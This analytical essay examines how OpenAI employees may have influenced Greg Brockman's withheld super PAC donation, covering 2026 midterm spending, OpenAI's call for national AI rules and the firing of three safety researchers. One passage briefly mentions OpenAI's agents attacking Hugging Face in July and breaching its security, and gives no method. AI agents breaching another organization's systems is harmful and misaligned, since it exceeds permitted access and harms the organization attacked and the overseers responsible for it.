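Leading the Future kept the $25 million that Greg and Anna Brockman had given it. Nobody has reported that they asked for any of it back or that they have given more since. In late October, Sledge's analysis of FEC records for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), still put the couple's total at $25 million, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). The donor records available then ran to mid-October at the latest. A gift in the last weeks of the campaign would first appear in the post-election report, due on December 3, and a gift to the network's nonprofit would not have to be disclosed.

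### Leading the Future's money and results

The missing $25 million does not seem to have held Leading the Future back. Its main super PAC had $31 million at the end of June, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that the biggest spending might still be ahead, but the group became cautious. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, although its latest reports showed $34 million in cash across the network. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites WIRED's figures showing that the group ended up spending about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left after the vote.

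If the Brockmans had paid the second installment, Leading the Future might have finished with about $45 million in the bank. A bigger balance could have made its managers bolder, but they were already leaving a lot of money unspent. The Brockmans' decision not to pay will probably affect what the group does next more than it affected the 2026 elections.

Observers attributed the caution to public hostility toward the industry, which explains it better than a shortage of funds. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog on corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centers and AI systems that nobody had asked for. A poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio found that about three-quarters would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had helped. Guardrails Alliance commissioned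 the poll, so the exact figure deserves some skepticism, but Leading the Future acted as if it expected a similar reaction from voters. A spokesperson for Public First, the rival network, claimed that Leading the Future's "biggest backers are walking away," but only the Brockmans are known to have given less than they pledged.

The group spent heavily on only one competitive general election race, and its candidate, Republican Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports nearly $4.1 million in AI money across the primary runoff and general election. Her figure may be lower because she was writing a day earlier.

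Candidates whom OpenAI employees and their allies supported did better. Leading the Future had spent $509,000 helping Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican, in the primary. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her in the general election, and she lost. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel, to whom OpenAI employees had donated directly, unseated a Republican congressman. But Democrats won so many difficult races that night, including Senate seats in Ohio, Texas and Kansas, that Buckhout and Graham might well have lost without any AI money on either side. Leading the Future still backed a respectable number of winners, but as White points out about the crypto and AI groups generally, most of the races they entered were for safe seats that their candidates were always going to win.

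The network did not become much more open about its methods either. Bot Mutiny, again following The Intercept, reports that the network's two partisan affiliates had paid $38.7 million to a pair of new Delaware companies for advertising, consulting and other services. Campaign Legal Center, an election law nonprofit, had complained to the FEC in May that this illegally hid which vendors were doing the work. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal, and the FEC lacks the quorum to rule on the complaint. OpenAI employees had objected to the super PAC's conduct as well as to Brockman's money, but they seem to have changed its conduct very little.

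In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His comment was stronger than any Brockman has made publicly, but a donor could agree with it and still share all of Leading the Future's goals.

### OpenAI's call for national rules

OpenAI's own policy changed much more than Leading the Future's did. On September 9, three weeks before the Times revealed Brockman's message, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules that would apply only to the few laboratories building the most powerful systems and would tighten as models became more capable. Lehane wanted Congress to pass a law before it adjourned and governments to agree on when AI development should slow down or stop.

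He also endorsed four California bills. Two concerned the independent organizations and auditors that would assess AI systems, one protected children and teenagers who use companion chatbots, and one required companies that make synthetic genes to follow federal screening standards. He wrote that states should keep passing such laws until Congress acted. Leading the Future also wanted a federal law, so he and the group disagreed mostly about how strict it should be and what should happen in the meantime.

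Some of the employees who had complained since February told Axios that they had helped change the company's policies. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills, and Lehane attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities." He did not mention staff pressure or super PACs.

A company would rarely announce that its staff had pushed it into a new policy, so his silence proves little. But by then OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to change its policy, including its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. One of Lehane's proposals would require AI companies to notify any organization whose security their models had breached, which is almost certainly a response to that attack. The June complaints were about a donation and would not on their own explain a proposal this detailed.

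An essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is more likely than the Slack thread to have influenced the policy, because Lehane cited it as a reason. Pachocki, who is also an employee, though a very senior one, had called for "extreme caution" as AI became able to help build its successors.

Lehane also borrowed an idea from Greg Brockman, who had said that defenders had a limited time to strengthen important computer systems with advanced AI before attackers caught up. So OpenAI was using its president's argument to support stricter rules while the super PAC he had helped fund was still campaigning for lighter ones.

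### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of how people influence an organization that disappoints them. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers take complaints more seriously from people who could leave. But when leaving is very easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organization loses its best critics.

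OpenAI's employees had considerable leverage when they objected, because they were hard to replace and could leave for Anthropic, which is nearby in San Francisco and hires the same kind of researcher. Slack also helped them. Someone who dislikes an executive's donation usually doesn't know how many coworkers agree, and asking them one at a time is slow and a little risky. In the June thread, 24 people expressed agreement with a click, where Jason Kwon could see it.

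Hirschman's warning that easy exit can weaken protest from within also applies. Anthropic's founders were the sort of people who would have objected to Leading the Future. After they left OpenAI, their former colleagues could threaten more credibly to quit but had fewer allies inside the company.

Research on other companies suggests that political influence at work usually runs from executives to employees. Ilona Babenko, Viktar Fedaseyeu and Song Zhang, in *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* (2020), compared the campaign donations of chief executives and employees at US public companies. Employees gave roughly three times as much money to candidates their CEO supported as to candidates the CEO did not. People may choose employers who share their politics, which would produce the same pattern without any influence. The economists therefore also examined CEO departures, including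 retirements and deaths, and found that the relationship held.

Anthropic looks like the companies in that study, since its employees gave to many of the same causes as Dario Amodei. At OpenAI, nearly all the known donors in the AI fight gave to the side opposing Brockman, the company's president. The comparison isn't exact, because Brockman is not the chief executive and Altman gave only small sums to candidates. It also covers only donors, so it would miss employees who adopted Brockman's views but gave no money.

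In *Ideological Misfit?* (2018), Sekou Bermiss and Rory McDonald used political donations to infer the politics of investment professionals at US private equity firms, and found that people whose politics did not match their firm's were more likely to leave. This makes the warning about losing researchers more believable in general, but the study concerned ordinary party politics in finance. A researcher at OpenAI may share Brockman's party but dislike his super PAC, or the reverse, and may stay despite a disagreement because the work is interesting.

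### The staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave in far larger numbers in November 2023, and that threat helped Brockman. After the board fired Altman, Brockman quit in protest, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought both men back.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had promised a job to anyone who wanted to leave, and the head of Salesforce offered to match their pay. Altman returned after five days, and three of the directors lost their seats. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, concluded that the threat of a brain drain had ended the attempt to remove Altman.

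The 2023 letter had several advantages over the June thread. More than 90 percent of the staff signed it, and the signers made a specific demand and had guaranteed jobs to go to if they quit. Microsoft and other investors wanted the same outcome. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had endangered. No published account of the June thread includes a demand or a deadline.

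But the outcome the employees wanted in June 2026 required far less pressure than the one in 2023. One wealthy couple only had to withhold a check, which they could do without admitting anything, while the 2023 board had to reverse itself in public and give up its own power. So the June protest could have mattered even though it was small.

### The October firings

On October 1, the day after the Times published Brockman's message, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. No published account links the firings to the dispute over Leading the Future. The three do not mention the super PAC in their letter, and none of the coverage places them in the June thread. The firings are relevant here because they concern how safely employees can speak and show that OpenAI was willing to lose people who are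 supposedly very hard to replace.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken its trust. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not disclose the specific violations or tie the firings to the Hugging Face investigation or to METR, the outside research firm auditing the incident.

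The three gave more detail. Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, reported being told in person, but not in writing, that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning readable to humans, and says OpenAI objected to how much Balesni talked to outside safety groups. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. According to the letter, the department failed to, and Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

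The researchers acknowledge that they dealt with outsiders and that Wang opened an email meant for someone else, but they deny that any of this broke the rules in force at the time. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI may have evidence to the contrary, such as messages showing that someone ignored a clear instruction. Companies also need to control confidential information, and they often can't discuss a dismissal in full. But until OpenAI gives specifics, outsiders can't tell whether it punished carelessness or changed the rules afterward.

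The researchers' larger concern was for their colleagues still at OpenAI. They warned that such abrupt firings were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past," and that everyone was now guessing what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to reaffirm that employees could raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to put in writing how staff may work with outside safety organizations. Wang was blunter on social media, telling the remaining employees that they "could be next, without being told why."

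Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) argue in an opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that OpenAI policed its safety staff more strictly than its own behavior. They point out that the firings came two days after Brockman signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent evaluators. Some of them help whistleblowers for a living, so they were unlikely to side with the employer, but they have the dates right, and the timing does look bad for OpenAI.

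A chilling effect is difficult to measure from outside, because outsiders can't see the complaints that employees decided not to make. Some signs suggest that any such effect was not severe. Forlini found that employees were still arguing about the firings a week later. Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished anyone for criticizing Brockman in June or for donating to Guardrails Alliance, although several of the donors had let reporters print their names.

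But an employee considering a similar complaint in November would have had more to worry about. The public knows what Brockman wrote only because someone leaked internal messages to reporters, and OpenAI had just fired three people in a dispute over sensitive information. Even someone who had no plans to leak might hesitate to join a thread that could end up in a newspaper.

The researchers ended their letter by recalling that "OpenAI is nothing without its people," which Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had posted during the revolt of 2023. The line was persuasive when nearly the whole company was threatening to leave. Scarce skills protect a single employee much less than a large group, and OpenAI could manage without these three people and chose when they left.

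### Whether employees should have this influence

Brockman's defenders can point out that Lehane's February memo promised every employee the freedom to donate. If coworkers can make a lawful donation too unpleasant to continue, they may next target someone with less money and a different unpopular cause. A researcher who gives to a candidate opposed to abortion, for instance, might face similar criticism on Slack.

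That is a good reason for colleagues to leave most donations alone, but Brockman himself had tied this one to OpenAI's mission. He also had much less to fear from his critics than they had from him, because an engineer cannot fire OpenAI's president. California's Labor Code bars employers from threatening to fire workers to control their politics, but it does not protect executives from their staff's disapproval, presumably because executives rarely need that protection. Brockman remained free to send the money on June 12.

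Bruce Freed advised boards to consider the reputational risk of executives' giving, which would make directors responsible for the problem. Directors answer for the whole company, so they are better placed than a group of annoyed employees to weigh a donor's freedom against that risk. They could, for example, require senior executives to tell them before giving a large sum to a group that campaigns on AI. There is no public sign that OpenAI's board did anything like this. Fearn observed that OpenAI could formally separate Brockman's spending from the company, but that its researchers were treating it as an OpenAI problem anyway.

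Few employees are known to have objected, and those who did had no mandate from their colleagues. According to Korbak and colleagues, many more OpenAI employees, 394, signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, but it was not about Brockman's money, and 394 would still have been only about 13 percent of the 3,000 people who worked there in 2025. An executive who judges employee opinion by the busiest Slack channel will probably overestimate how many employees care about politics at all.

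Still, even a few employees could correctly tell Brockman that people in Washington were confusing OpenAI with Leading the Future. The size of the group would matter more if its members had demanded that OpenAI adopt their politics, but they were asking its president to stop causing them trouble, which required less support.

Sneha Revanur of Encode was more positive about the employees' influence. In July, before the firings, she thought they felt able to oppose their leaders, which is harder to be confident about now. She also thought they saw AI's risks best. That is a reason for legislators to listen to researchers about AI models, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much money goes into an election, about which they know no more than other voters.

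Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from a small number of AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups. It objects to such spending because it is far beyond what nearly all Americans can afford. The Brockmans' $25 million is roughly a seventh of that total. By that argument, it is good that another $25 million stayed out of the election, but Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe's gifts of $200,000 are also more than most people can afford.

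Employees are also an unreliable check on large donors. Any influence OpenAI's employees had on Brockman depended on his working every day among people who disliked what he was funding and whom he needed to keep. No comparable staff protest has been reported at the investment firm run by Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave Leading the Future twice as much as Brockman.
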